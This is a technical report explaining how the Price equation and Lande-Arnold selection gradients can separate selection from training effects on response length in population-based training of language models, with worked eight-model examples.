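# Using the Price equation to test for indirect selection on response length in population-based training

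## Population-based training and the question of response length

Population-based training (PBT) trains several neural networks in parallel and periodically replaces the low scorers with copies of the high scorers. The copies continue training with slightly altered settings. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the method in 2017, mainly to avoid tuning those settings by hand. By 2026, others were applying it to large language models.

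Population-based training is a lot like breeding. Someone who breeds only from the fastest horses may find, after some generations, that the horses also have longer legs, and may wonder whether the cause was the breeding, better feed or luck. The same question arises about response length in language models. Length, counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), can drift up or down over a training run without anyone having asked for it, and long answers cost money and take time to read. Biologists address such questions with the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to change between parent and offspring.

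### How the method works

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Hyperparameters are the numbers that control this process, such as the size of each step or how many examples go into it, and somebody has to choose them. *Population based training of neural networks* (Jaderberg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the method, describes the two usual ways of choosing. The first is to train many models at once with random hyperparameters and keep the best, which uses most of the computing on bad choices. The second is to adjust the hyperparameters by hand from run to run, which can take months. Population-based training (PBT) starts like the random search and then shares results among the models.

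In the algorithm that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, set out, every model in the population goes through the same cycle, at its own pace:

1. It trains for a while under its current hyperparameters.
2. A test gives it a score.
3. If enough training has passed since its last change, the program compares that score with the rest of the population. A weak model loses its weights and hyperparameters and receives those of a stronger one.
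4. The program changes the copied hyperparameters at random.
5. Training resumes.

In one version of the game-playing experiments, a model in the bottom 20% received the weights of a model drawn at random from the top 20%, and the program could then multiply each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8. Populations had 10 to 80 models. On a set of 3D navigation tasks, a population of 40 reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search with the same number of models.

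A copied network starts with everything its parent learned, unlike a blacksmith's children, who do not inherit the blacksmith's muscular arms. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) calls this heritable learning and gives the cloning of a strong agent over a weaker one as one example. So if a model's answers grow longer during training and the program then copies that model, the copies start out giving the longer answers.

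### Population-Based Post-Training

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, present the fullest version of population-based training for language models so far in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They start from a model that already writes fluent text and improve it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one, and the weight updates make the successful kind of answer more probable. Their main experiments run eight learners at a time. All eight start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, except on the Gaia2 benchmark, where they start from the nine-billion-parameter version. Each learner has four GPUs and trains for 66 hours, or 90 on Gaia2.

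After each validation test the program takes one of three actions for the model in question: keep it as it is, perturb its hyperparameters, or replace it. With all eight models in the comparison, the top three always carry on unchanged and only the bottom two are at risk. What happens to those two depends on how far they trail the best model:

- The program replaces a model if the gap is larger than both the standard deviation of the population's scores and 5% of the best score.
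- It perturbs a model if the gap is smaller than that but still larger than both a tenth of the standard deviation and 2% of the best score.
- Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

A replaced model receives the weights of a donor drawn at random from a pool. The pool holds the current top three models and up to ten earlier checkpoints (saved states of a model) that scored at least as well as the current best. Each hyperparameter is equally likely to come from the donor or the old model, and random changes follow. The eight-learner run on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, had 82 replacements.

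The models train at different speeds, so comparing their latest states would favour whichever had used the most computing. Xu and colleagues instead compare models at equal accumulated running time. Long answers take longer to generate, so a model that writes them gets through fewer updates in the same time and, other things being equal, should be at a disadvantage in the comparison.

On Enigmata, the gain from population-based training depended heavily on the starting hyperparameters. When Xu and colleagues started from hyperparameters they had tuned by hand, the eight models in the population averaged 77.59% on the test puzzles, compared with 75.40% for eight models trained independently. When they started from deliberately poor hyperparameters, the population averaged 76.40% and the independent models 40.87%, because the independent runs improved at first and then collapsed. The two-point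 gap is modest for a comparison between single populations, but the 35-point gap leaves little doubt that population-based training helped. They also ran a version that copied models but never changed their hyperparameters, which scored 77.73% from the good start and 70.07% from the poor one. Copying alone therefore produced most of the gain, and copying is the step through which selection could act on length.

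### Reward and selection score

Such a system uses two different scores, and the question about length can't be stated without distinguishing them. The *reward* rates a single response and guides the updates to one model's weights. The *selection score* rates a whole model and determines which models the program copies. Xu and colleagues call the selection score "fitness", which can cause confusion because biologists use that word for the number of offspring an organism actually leaves.

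On Enigmata, the reward and the selection score are closely related. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the selection score is the share of correct answers on 229 validation puzzles, each attempted twice. The two differ more on AppWorld, where models carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. A response that passes three of a task's four checks earns a reward of 0.75, but the selection score counts the task as a failure. PBT has allowed for such a difference from the start. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted to select on the measure that people care about even where ordinary training cannot optimise it directly. For example, they selected translation models by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

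Neither score on Enigmata contains a term for length, and Xu and colleagues state that the reward has no length penalty. Length can still affect the score, because an answer that reaches the limit of 24,576 tokens scores zero. The model's instructions also include the number of tokens remaining. On Gaia2 and AppWorld, the cap on the length of each message is a hyperparameter that the program can change and copy, so a looser cap could spread through the population, and longer messages could spread with it.

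### Four ways for answers to get longer

An invented population of eight models, A to H, illustrates the problem. Their selection scores and mean response lengths are below, with length measured on a fixed set of prompts.

| Model | Selection score (%) | Mean length (tokens) | Models descended from it after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1,200 | 2 |
| B | 78 | 1,000 | 2 |
| C | 77 | 1,100 | 1 |
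| D | 75 | 900 | 1 |
| E | 74 | 1,000 | 1 |
| F | 73 | 1,000 | 1 |
| G | 72 | 800 | 0 |
| H | 71 | 1,000 | 0 |

G and H trail A by eight and nine points, which is enough for both to be replaced under the rule of Xu and colleagues. Suppose the draw replaces one with a copy of A and the other with a copy of B. Copying raises the average response length from 1,000 tokens to 1,050. All eight then train for another stretch, and the average rises to 1,080.

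*Covariance* measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each model's differences from the average on the two quantities, then averaging the products over all models. *Regression* fits the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another, and the line's slope is the expected difference in the predicted quantity for each unit of the other. In the table, the covariance of score and length is 225 (in points times tokens), and the regression line rises by 1.8 points for every extra 100 tokens, so models with longer responses tend to score higher. Neither number shows why they do, or why the average length grew.

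Longer responses in the population could have four explanations: the score included length, copying favoured a trait correlated with length, training lengthened each model's answers, or the increase happened by chance.

Scoring length is common, though the aim is usually to make answers shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several such methods, including RLOO-LP, which lowers the reward of a correct answer that is long relative to other correct answers to the same prompt, and DRPO, which gives short correct answers more weight in training. A bonus for length in either the reward or the selection score would have the opposite effect and would explain longer answers. This explanation is the easiest to check, because one can read the scoring code.

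Indirect selection is harder to see. Suppose that some models check their arithmetic before they answer, which raises accuracy but uses more tokens. The program copies the accurate models, the copies also check their arithmetic, and the average answer gets longer, even though length appears nowhere in the code. If the extra tokens themselves made the answers more accurate, length would contribute directly to the score, but the table would look the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring other traits besides length.

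Alternatively, the increase in length may have nothing to do with copying, because reinforcement learning can lengthen the answers of a model trained alone. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a small reasoning model on only four olympiad problems, and the model's answers grew longer as the training loss fell. If eight such models were trained side by side, their average length would rise even if the program never copied any of them. In the invented population, the 30 tokens added after copying are this kind of increase.

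The remaining explanation is luck, a serious possibility when a population has eight members and the program replaces two at a time. A model can reach the top because it did well by chance on a small validation test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) explains the general effect. When one picks the best-measured of several candidates, part of its measured lead is noise, so its true advantage is smaller on average. If the lucky model also writes long responses, length rises for no reason that would repeat in a second run. A model can also gain a real advantage by chance. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that agents which happened to find something good while exploring spread quickly through the population, presumably with all their other habits.

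Several of these can operate in the same run. In the example, the 50 tokens that copying added could come partly from indirect selection and partly from chance. Selection could also favor longer answers while training shortens them faster than selection lengthens them.

In the rest of this report, length is *reinforced without being rewarded* when copying systematically favours models with longer answers, although neither the reward nor the selection score contains a term for length. This excludes cases where models with longer answers are copied more often by chance. It also excludes growth in length during each model's own training. That growth may be just as unintended, but it can happen without a population, and the remedy would be to change the training method, not the rule for copying.

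### What others have measured

As of early December 2026, no known study applies the Price equation to response length in population-based training, although there is separate work on each of the three.

The mathematics is well established. Frank shows that the Price equation covers a wide range of learning algorithms, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it while developing a model of AI systems that design their own successors. Both works are theoretical and do not measure length. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, ran an experiment much closer to the test. They applied the equation to self-copying computer programs, with program length as one of the traits, and found weak selection on length and none on a neutral marker. The most similar work on language models is *value dynamics*, a project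 posted on the forum LessWrong. It uses the same selection theory to track traits such as a taste for risky gambles as a model trains on those of its own answers that a judge picks. However, the selection is among answers rather than models, and length is not one of the traits.

Length data from populations of language models are scarce, and the two available cases show opposite results. In *PopuLoRA*, Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained populations of "teacher" models that pose problems and "student" models that solve them. Mean response length grew to about 1,000 tokens, while it fell to about 250 for a single model that posed problems to itself. They attribute the growth to harder problems, which is plausible because the single model had drifted towards trivial ones. But this means the two averages come from answers to different problems. A test of selection on length has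 to use the same prompts throughout, or it will partly measure the effect of the prompts.

Xu and colleagues report that in a larger run on Enigmata with 16 models, output length dropped quickly from the starting model's level and then flattened out. Later gains in accuracy accompanied falling entropy (rank correlation −0.71), meaning that the models spread probability less widely over possible next tokens. The zero given to truncated answers is an obvious possible cause of the early drop, but it could have acted through either score, by changing the weight updates within each model or by causing the replacement of models that kept running out of tokens. Xu and colleagues do not separate these two effects. Their system records every evaluated checkpoint with its score and running time, and they trace the best one's ancestry back through the replacements. With the full family tree, and each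 model's mean length on fixed prompts just before and just after every round of copying, one could work out how much of the fall came from weight updates and how much from replacement.

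## The Price equation for one round of copying and training

The calculation takes three numbers for each model: its mean response length just before copying, the number of its descendants, and their mean response length just before the next copying. In 1970, George Price published the equation that combines these numbers. He wrote it for gene frequencies and soon extended it to other kinds of change.

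Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains the idea with three apples whose qualities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. A shopper who takes only the best apple raises the average by 0.4, to 0.9. If the shopper first squeezes all three and each loses 0.05, the chosen apple's quality is 0.85. The average then rises by only 0.35, which is 0.4 from choosing minus 0.05 from squeezing. In population-based training, copying corresponds to choosing and training to squeezing, except that training usually improves the models.

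### The derivation

Let z be a model's mean response length just before copying. The model's copy number, w, is the number of models in the next round that descend from it. A replaced model has w = 0. A model that is kept but not copied counts as its own descendant and has w = 1, and one that is kept and copied once has w = 2. The population stays the same size, so w averages 1.

Let z′ be the mean length of a model's descendants just before the next copying, and let Δz = z′ − z be the difference between descendants and parent. E(…) stands for the average over all the parents, and Δz̄ for the change in the population's average length. The derivation in Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, then takes five lines:

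1. Δz̄ = E(w z′) − E(z). The new average includes each parent's descendants as many times as there are descendants.
2. Δz̄ = E(w (z + Δz)) − E(z). This replaces z′ with the parent's length plus the difference.
3. Δz̄ = E(w z) − E(z) + E(w Δz). This multiplies out the bracket.
4. Δz̄ = E(w z) − E(w) E(z) + E(w Δz). Because E(w) is 1, multiplying by it changes nothing.
5. Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz). The covariance of two quantities equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

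Cov(w, z) is the *selection term*. It is positive when models with longer answers leave more descendants than models with shorter ones. E(w Δz) is the *transmission bias*, the average change in answer length between a model and its descendants. Multiplying by w means that a model with two descendants counts twice and a model with none doesn't count.

The derivation uses only definitions and the fact that w averages 1. It requires no assumption about why some models have more descendants than others, which makes the equation very general and, as its critics complain, rather empty.

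### Eight models, one round

For the eight models A to H, the 50 tokens that copying added are the selection term in the Price equation, and the 30 that training added are the transmission bias. From here on, the example is a second invented population with rounder numbers, which are easier to work with.

Models 1 to 8 have the accuracies and lengths below. The program replaces models 1 and 2, the two least accurate, with one copy each of models 7 and 8, the two most accurate. Models 1 and 2 trail the best by six points, which is enough to replace them under the rule of Xu and colleagues. Training then adds 30 tokens to the answers of models 3 to 6, and 40 tokens to those of models 7 and 8 and their copies.

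| Model | Accuracy (%) | Length z | Copy number w | (w − 1)(z − 600) | Descendants' length z′ | w Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 400 | 0 | 200 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 57 | 500 | 0 | 100 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 59 | 500 | 1 | 0 | 530 | 30 |
| 4 | 59 | 600 | 1 | 0 | 630 | 30 |
| 5 | 61 | 600 | 1 | 0 | 630 | 30 |
| 6 | 61 | 700 | 1 | 0 | 730 | 30 |
| 7 | 63 | 700 | 2 | 100 | 740 | 80 |
| 8 | 63 | 800 | 2 | 200 | 840 | 80 |
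| Average | 60 | 600 | 1 | **75** | 710 (over all eight descendants) | **35** |

The selection term is +75 tokens and the transmission bias is +35, so the average rises by 110 tokens, from 600 to 710, even though training lengthened no model's answers by more than 40. The two terms can also cancel. If training had shortened every model's answers by 75 tokens, the average would have stayed at 600, and a plot of it would have shown neither effect.

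Only copy number goes into the selection term, and accuracy matters only through its effect on copying. The covariance of accuracy and length in the table is 250 (in points times tokens), but it doesn't measure selection. According to Gardner, a covariance describes selection only if one of its two quantities is a growth factor, the ratio of later share to earlier share. If the differences in accuracy were half as large, with scores from 58.5% to 61.5%, the covariance of accuracy and length would be 125. But models 1 and 2 would trail the best by three points, just under 5% of the best score, so the program would only alter their hyperparameters. Every model would have w = 1, and the selection term would be zero.

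The selection term also equals the slope of the regression of copy number on length, multiplied by the variance of length (the average squared difference from the mean). Here the slope is 0.005 descendants per token and the variance is 15,000, which gives 75 again. Copying therefore cannot shift the average length unless the models differ in length. Copying can also reduce the variance, which in the example falls from 15,000 to 9,375 as soon as the program has replaced models 1 and 2.

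Gardner explains that slope times variance gives the correct change in the average however badly the regression line fits the points. The equation therefore doesn't assume a straight-line relation between trait and reproduction, though some biologists have taken the regression line to mean that it does.

Anyone repeating the calculation should divide by the number of models when computing the covariance. Many statistics programs divide by one less, which is usual when estimating from a sample of a larger population. In the example, that would give 86 tokens instead of 75, and the two terms would no longer add up to 110.

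### When to measure

The split depends on when one measures the models (biologists call this measurement the census). In the example, the parents are the eight models just before copying and the offspring are the eight models just before the next copying, so all the training in between counts as transmission.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the transmission bias contains every cause of change except unequal copying, and gives lightning strikes and new sources of food as examples. In biology the term often covers small errors such as mutations, but in PBT the program copies weights exactly, and most of the term comes from hours of deliberate training.

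We also have to define which model descends from which. In the system of Xu and colleagues, a replaced model keeps some of its old hyperparameters, so in a sense it has two parents. The natural choice is to trace descent through the weights, because they contain what the model has learned. If a copy of the 800-token model drops to 700 tokens during training, it still counts as that model's descendant, and the loss of 100 tokens is part of the transmission term.

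Measuring the parents just *after* copying instead, at the start of the training that precedes the next copying, can give a completely different result. Suppose that models 1 to 8 all began with the same weights, like the learners of Xu and colleagues, and wrote 500 tokens, and that training then spread them out to the lengths in the table. After the first copying the average is 675 tokens, a rise of 175. The selection term calculated from the starting lengths is zero, because those lengths were all the same and so had no covariance with anything. The whole 175 tokens would count as transmission, although the program replaced two models that wrote short answers with copies of two that wrote long ones.

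A different form of the equation, which Frank also gives, avoids this result:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

The covariance now uses the lengths after training, and every model's change counts equally, whether or not the program copied it. For the early census it gives 75 tokens for selection and 100 for training. This makes sense because training had taken the eight models from 500 tokens to an average of 600 before any copying took place. The philosopher Samir Okasha generally prefers this form because it keeps copying out of the transmission part, while Frank sees uses for both. In PBT the choice depends on when the census is taken. If the parents are the models just before copying, the second form requires the lengths that models 1 and 2 would have reached had they gone on training, which no log contains. The standard form doesn't need those lengths, because a model with w = 0 drops out of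 the transmission bias. Measuring just before copying is the better choice because it records the models as they are when the program compares them, and the standard form then needs only numbers that can be recorded.

The ratio of the selection term to the transmission bias also depends on how much training happens between copyings. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes a general pattern in biology in which transmission dominates more when more change takes place inside lineages for each round of selection between them. If the eight models trained for twice as long before the next copying and their answers lengthened at the same rate, the transmission bias would be +70 tokens instead of +35, while the selection term would still be +75. Xu and colleagues require at least 40 minutes of running time between changes to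 a model. With a longer wait, training would account for a larger share of the growth in each round even if copying favoured long answers just as strongly. Comparing the ratio between two PBT systems would therefore be misleading.

### Separating new settings from training

A copied model's answers can change in length at two points before the next copying: when the program alters its settings and when training resumes. Potter, Bassett and De Jong (2003), in *Visualizing Evolvability with Price's Equation*, worked out how to separate such steps in evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions to a problem by copying, combining and randomly altering candidates. They gave each procedure that alters a candidate its own term. For PBT this means measuring length once more, after the settings have changed and before training resumes:

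Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w a) + E(w b)

Here *a* is the average change in length among a model's descendants when the settings change, *b* is the average change during training, and the two add up to Δz.

The distinction matters because some settings can change the length of answers before any further training. The learning rate, which determines the size of each weight update, affects length only through later training. But the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token, has an immediate effect. Xu and colleagues let the program change the temperature at which each model takes its validation test, and they mention that higher temperatures can produce longer answers. The cap on message length also acts immediately. On Gaia2 it starts at 6,000 tokens and can range from 4,000 to 10,000. A single random change multiplies or divides a setting by a factor between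 1.1 and 1.5, so the cap could go from 6,000 to 9,000 in one step. A model that often reached the old cap would then write longer messages with the same weights.

In the example, all 35 tokens of transmission bias came from training. If a higher temperature had instead caused 20 of the 40 extra tokens for each of the two new copies, the settings term would be 2 × 20 / 8 = +5 tokens, and training would account for the remaining +30.

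Biologists call this kind of change plasticity. *Derivation of the Price equation*, a supplement in the *Belgian Journal of Zoology*, notes that transmission bias can include the response of offspring to an environment that differs from their parents'. A biologist can remove the effect by raising both generations in the same conditions, and the same method works here. If every model answers the test prompts at one fixed temperature and under one fixed cap, *a* becomes zero and length depends only on the weights. But the program compared the models under their current settings, not these fixed ones, and a model may have won partly because its cap was high. It seems best to measure length both ways, which requires extra sampling but no extra training.

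In *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004) tested the method and found that the averages can mislead even after the split. They ran an evolutionary algorithm on the Schwefel function, a standard test problem with many peaks, whose second-highest peak is far from the highest. Each candidate consisted of 30 numbers, and each generation had 500 parents and 1,000 offspring. Offspring could combine numbers from two parents (crossover), and all had small random changes (mutation). Using the candidates' score as the trait, Bassett and colleagues compared mutation whose typical size was fixed with mutation whose typical size adapted during the run, with 100 runs of each.

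With fixed mutation, crossover and mutation each had an average effect close to zero, and selection appeared to account for all the improvement. But selection can only pick from what the other steps produce. Bassett and colleagues looked at the spread of the effects instead of the average and found that crossover produced many offspring far better or far worse than their parents, while mutation made only small adjustments. The spread also helped explain why the runs with adaptive mutation took longer to reach the optimum. Adaptive mutation did so much damage that the effect of crossover in the early generations was to repair it.

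Response length could behave similarly. If random changes to the cap lengthen some models' messages by 200 tokens and shorten others' by 200, the settings term is zero, but those changes may create most of the length differences that the next round of copying acts on. A useful record would therefore include the spread of *a* and *b* across models as well as their averages.

### Copying without a common clock

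In the example, all eight models stop, the program compares them, and they all start again together. Real systems rarely work like this. In the system of Xu and colleagues, a new validation result for one learner triggers a decision about that learner only, while the others keep training, so the learners don't begin a round at the same time. On Enigmata, validation tests of the same learner were typically about 0.4 hours apart.

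The equation needs two populations and a record of who descends from whom, and it doesn't matter how much time separates them. The simplest solution is to treat every replacement as a tiny round of its own. One model drops out, one gains a copy, and the other copy numbers stay at 1. The selection term then reduces to

(donor's length − replaced model's length) / number of models

In the example, replacing model 1 with a copy of model 7 raises the average by (700 − 400) / 8 = 37.5 tokens. Replacing model 2 with a copy of model 8 raises it by (800 − 500) / 8 = 37.5 tokens, for the same total of 75. Between replacements, all change in the average comes from settings and training.

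These small terms add up exactly over a run, because the offspring of one interval are the parents of the next. If the donors in the 82 replacements on Enigmata wrote on average 40 tokens more than the models they replaced, copying would have contributed 82 × 40 / 8 = 410 tokens to the change in average response length, or an average of 5 tokens per replacement.

Treating several rounds as one can change the split between selection and transmission. In a second copying, the program in the example replaces the 530-token model and one of the 630-token models with copies of the two 840-token models. This adds 65 tokens and brings the average to 775. Adding the rounds gives 140 tokens for selection and 35 for transmission. Treating them as a single round, by counting how many of the final eight models descend from each of the original eight, gives 137.5 and 37.5. The total is the same, but the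 second copying favoured lineages that had lengthened more in training, and the single-round calculation counts part of that effect as transmission. If a whole run starts from one set of weights, this calculation cannot detect selection at all, because the founders are identical and the selection term is therefore zero.

Old checkpoints are a bigger complication. Because models are compared at equal running time, a learner that is ahead of the others is represented by an earlier checkpoint, and the donor pool also includes past checkpoints. A replaced model can therefore receive weights that no learner currently has, so the copy has no parent in the present population. Frank describes an extension of the equation by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that handles such cases. It was designed to account for immigrants and adds a third term for descendants with no ancestor among the parents.

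For response length, it is more convenient to use the old checkpoint's length as the donor's length in the formula for a single replacement, which still gives the right change in the average. Suppose model 2, which writes 500 tokens, receives a past version of model 8 that wrote 760. The average rises by (760 − 500) / 8 = 32.5 tokens. Treating the current model 8 as the parent instead gives 37.5 tokens of selection and −5 of transmission. This is also legitimate, but it assigns a loss of 40 tokens to a step that involved no training. Counting replacements from old checkpoints separately avoids this problem.

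The same list should mark two other kinds of replacement. A learner can receive its own past checkpoint, which undoes some of its training and gives no other model an extra descendant. After a crash or a long wait without a new validation result, the system also forces a change, which may be a replacement, regardless of the learner's score. The selection term includes these forced replacements because it measures all unequal copying, even when it is unrelated to performance.

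The developers may also not care about the average over eight models, since they may keep only the best one at the end. Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2005), in *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, raised this problem for evolutionary algorithms and adapted the equation to follow the top of the population instead. The average is better for testing whether copying favours long answers, because it uses data from all the models that the program replaced or copied.

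### The objection that an identity tests nothing

The most serious objection to the Price equation is that it holds for any data, so it cannot be wrong. If the program had chosen which models to copy at random, the equation would still give a selection term and a transmission bias that sum to the change in mean response length. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to songs, concedes that both sides contain only quantities that have already been calculated, and that the quantities from one generation don't predict those of the next.

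Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, makes the complaint about the regression form more precise. The usual regression form corresponds to a statistical model in which reproduction depends linearly on the trait. Adding a squared or cubed term to the model gives another equation of the same kind. All of these equations are identities, but their coefficients differ, and a model's coefficients describe how the trait affects reproduction only if the model is a good description of the process that produced the data. Choosing the model requires ordinary statistics, because the Price equation provides no basis for the choice.

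The selection term can be zero even when copying favours certain lengths. Suppose the eight models have the lengths in the table, but the two 600-token models leave two descendants each, the 500-token and 700-token models leave one each, and the 400-token and 800-token models leave none. The regression line is flat and the selection term is correctly zero, because copying has not changed the average length. Length was still related to copying, since the program dropped the models at both extremes. A regression with a squared term would show a peak at 600 tokens.

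Van Veelen also warns about small numbers. In one of his examples, the population has two members, one with a certain gene and two offspring, the other with neither. The regression coefficient is 2, but it would be absurd to report that as the effect of the gene. He argues that having data on the whole population doesn't solve this problem. If a genetic disorder affects one person in a million, a doctor may have data on every patient born in Britain over several years and still know little about the next patient's chances, because there were only a handful. Similarly, the +75 tokens are exactly what happened among the eight language models, but they are weak evidence about how length affects a model's chances of being copied.

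Defenders of the equation accept most of this. Frank believes he was the first to call it a mathematical tautology, in 1995, and he didn't mean it as a criticism. A tautology in this sense is the same quantity written in another way, like a total variance split into its components. *Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives methods for training neural networks from the Price equation, calls it "foundational, albeit tautological". Price intended the mathematics for building theories and clarifying ideas "rather than for numerical calculation", so putting token counts into it departs from the use he intended.

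Gardner uses the football joke to defend the usefulness of the Price equation. A child learning the game needs to be told that you win by scoring more goals than the other team, because that is the aim of the game. Similarly, the Price equation defines selection in general, which a model of one particular population can't do. Gardner gives the example of altruism. Biologists argued for decades over whether selection among relatives or selection among groups explained it better, until the equation helped to show that the two accounts divided up the same quantity in different ways.

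Van Veelen is right about testing, and for response length this means that a positive selection term by itself doesn't show that copying favours long answers. The equation is useful for working out which lengths to record and when, and it shows that accuracy can't substitute for copy number. It also helps catch errors in the records. If the terms don't add up to the observed change in average length, a measurement is missing or the family tree is wrong, which could easily happen in a system with 82 replacements and donors from the archive.

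Testing requires an added assumption about how the copy numbers arose. One way to add it, from Gardner, is to replace each model's actual number of descendants with the number expected over all possible outcomes. In PBT, part of this expectation is easy to calculate because the program draws donors from a known pool. Suppose the pool in the example contains only models 7 and 8, so that each of the two replaced models is equally likely to receive either donor. The selection term is 62.5 tokens if both draws fall on model 7, 87.5 if both fall on model 8, and 75 if each is drawn once. The expected value is 75, and any difference from it is due to chance in the draw. Chance in the validation scores is harder to remove because it affects which models are in the pool.

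Frank's review describes another kind of assumption, that copy number depends on length and on some other measured trait. Fitting a regression with both traits and substituting it into the selection term divides the 75 tokens into a part tied to length itself and a part that comes from length's correlation with the other trait. If the regression leaves out a trait that matters, the two parts will still add up to 75, but the division between them will be wrong.

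## Direct selection, indirect selection and by-products

The two terms of the Price equation are selection and transmission, not direct and indirect selection. Direct and indirect selection on length both contribute to the selection term, Cov(w, z), because models with longer answers leave more descendants in either case. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multivariate Responses to Selection*, warn that the covariance between a trait and reproduction cannot distinguish selection on the trait itself from selection on correlated traits. In the example, the 75 tokens that copying added could be due to selection on length, on accuracy or on an unmeasured trait.

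A regression on several traits can help separate these possibilities. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, shows that such a regression divides only the selection term and leaves the transmission bias unchanged.

### Selection gradients

The method for dividing the term comes from *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983). Field biologists had usually measured selection one trait at a time. Lande and Arnold regressed reproduction on all the measured traits together, following a suggestion by the statistician Karl Pearson that Hereford and colleagues (2004) describe as forgotten. Each trait's coefficient is its *selection gradient*, written β, which is the expected difference in copy number per unit of the trait when the other traits in the regression stay the same.

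With length z and accuracy a as the two traits, the regression is

w = 1 + β_z (z − z̄) + β_a (a − ā) + e

where the bars mark averages and e is the part of a model's copy number that the fit misses. Taking the covariance of both sides with length gives

Cov(w, z) = β_z Var(z) + β_a Cov(a, z)

The e drops out because the regression leaves it uncorrelated with every trait included. The first term on the right is direct selection on length, and the second is indirect selection through accuracy. Taking the covariance with accuracy instead gives a second equation of the same kind. Biologists write the whole set as s = Pβ, where s is the vector of selection terms for all the traits, P is the matrix of their variances and covariances, and β is the vector of gradients.

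In the example, the variance of length is 15,000, the variance of accuracy is 5, and their covariance is 250. Copying raises average accuracy from 60% to 61.5%, so the selection term for accuracy is 1.5 points. The two equations are therefore

- for length: 75 = 15,000 β_z + 250 β_a
- for accuracy: 1.5 = 250 β_z + 5 β_a

Multiplying the second equation by 50 gives 75 = 12,500 β_z + 250 β_a. Both equations can hold only if β_z is zero, which makes β_a equal to 0.3. Each extra point of accuracy is associated with 0.3 more descendants, and length does not predict the number of descendants once accuracy is fixed. Indirect selection accounts for all 75 tokens, because 0.3 × 250 = 75.

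The direct and indirect parts can also have opposite signs. Holsinger (2001), in *Selection on multiple characters*, describes one of Lande and Arnold's examples, 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than average, by 0.06 standard deviations, yet the selection gradient for thorax size was strongly positive, at 0.58. Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have long wings (a correlation of 0.71), and selection against long wings was even stronger, at −0.74. Selection on wings therefore contributed 0.71 × −0.74 = −0.53 to the difference in thorax size, and two other traits contributed another −0.12. Together, these indirect effects slightly outweighed the direct one. Response length could likewise fall after copying even if longer answers had a direct advantage.

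Beak length in Darwin's finches is closer to a pure by-product. In 1977 a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major killed most of the finches. The birds ate the small seeds first, so the survivors had to crack large ones. *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a textbook note from CSHL Press, explains that every measured trait increased, but the selection gradients indicated selection mainly for heavier birds and deeper beaks, with no evidence of selection on beak length. Beaks probably got longer because birds with deeper beaks also tended to have longer ones.

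Such by-products can be large. Stinchcombe and colleagues grew 50 inbred lines of morning glory and found that selection favoured early flowering, with no significant selection gradient for final plant size. But late-flowering lines were also larger, so the predicted effect on the next generation was a loss of 8.6 leaves per plant. *Morphological Evolution* applies selection gradients outside biology, to find which physical traits selection acts on in evolving robots.

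### Why the score absorbs direct selection

The finch researchers had to discover what made some birds survive, whereas in population-based training the selection rule is written in the code. The program copies models by their selection score, so it treats two models with the same score alike, however long their answers are. Once the score is in the regression, no unscored trait, such as length or politeness, can have a direct effect. Anyone could therefore have predicted the zero for length in the example without any data.

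Length can still get a small coefficient when the program selects only on accuracy, because the regression fits a straight line while the program uses cut-offs. Suppose models 4 and 6 swap lengths, so that model 4 writes 700 tokens and model 6 writes 600. The program neither replaces nor copies these two, so the selection term is still 75. But the covariance of accuracy and length falls from 250 to 225, and solving the equations again gives β_z ≈ 0.0015 and β_a ≈ 0.23. The split now attributes 23 of the 75 tokens to direct selection on length.

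A model's expected number of descendants is a better predictor than its accuracy. This is the number that the program's rule gives the model for its score, averaged over the random choice of donors. In the example it is 0, 1 or 2, and it accounts for all of the copying, so the coefficient on length returns to zero. If length still had a nonzero coefficient in a real run, the cause would be luck in the draw of donors or some path to copying that bypasses the score.

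Length can matter even when its direct effect is zero. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, give the example of an animal whose leg length affects only its running speed, and whose speed determines whether it escapes predators. Long legs help it survive, but in a regression of survival on both traits, all of the direct effect goes to speed and none to leg length. In PBT, accuracy plays the role of running speed, so it is more informative to test whether length helps to cause the score.

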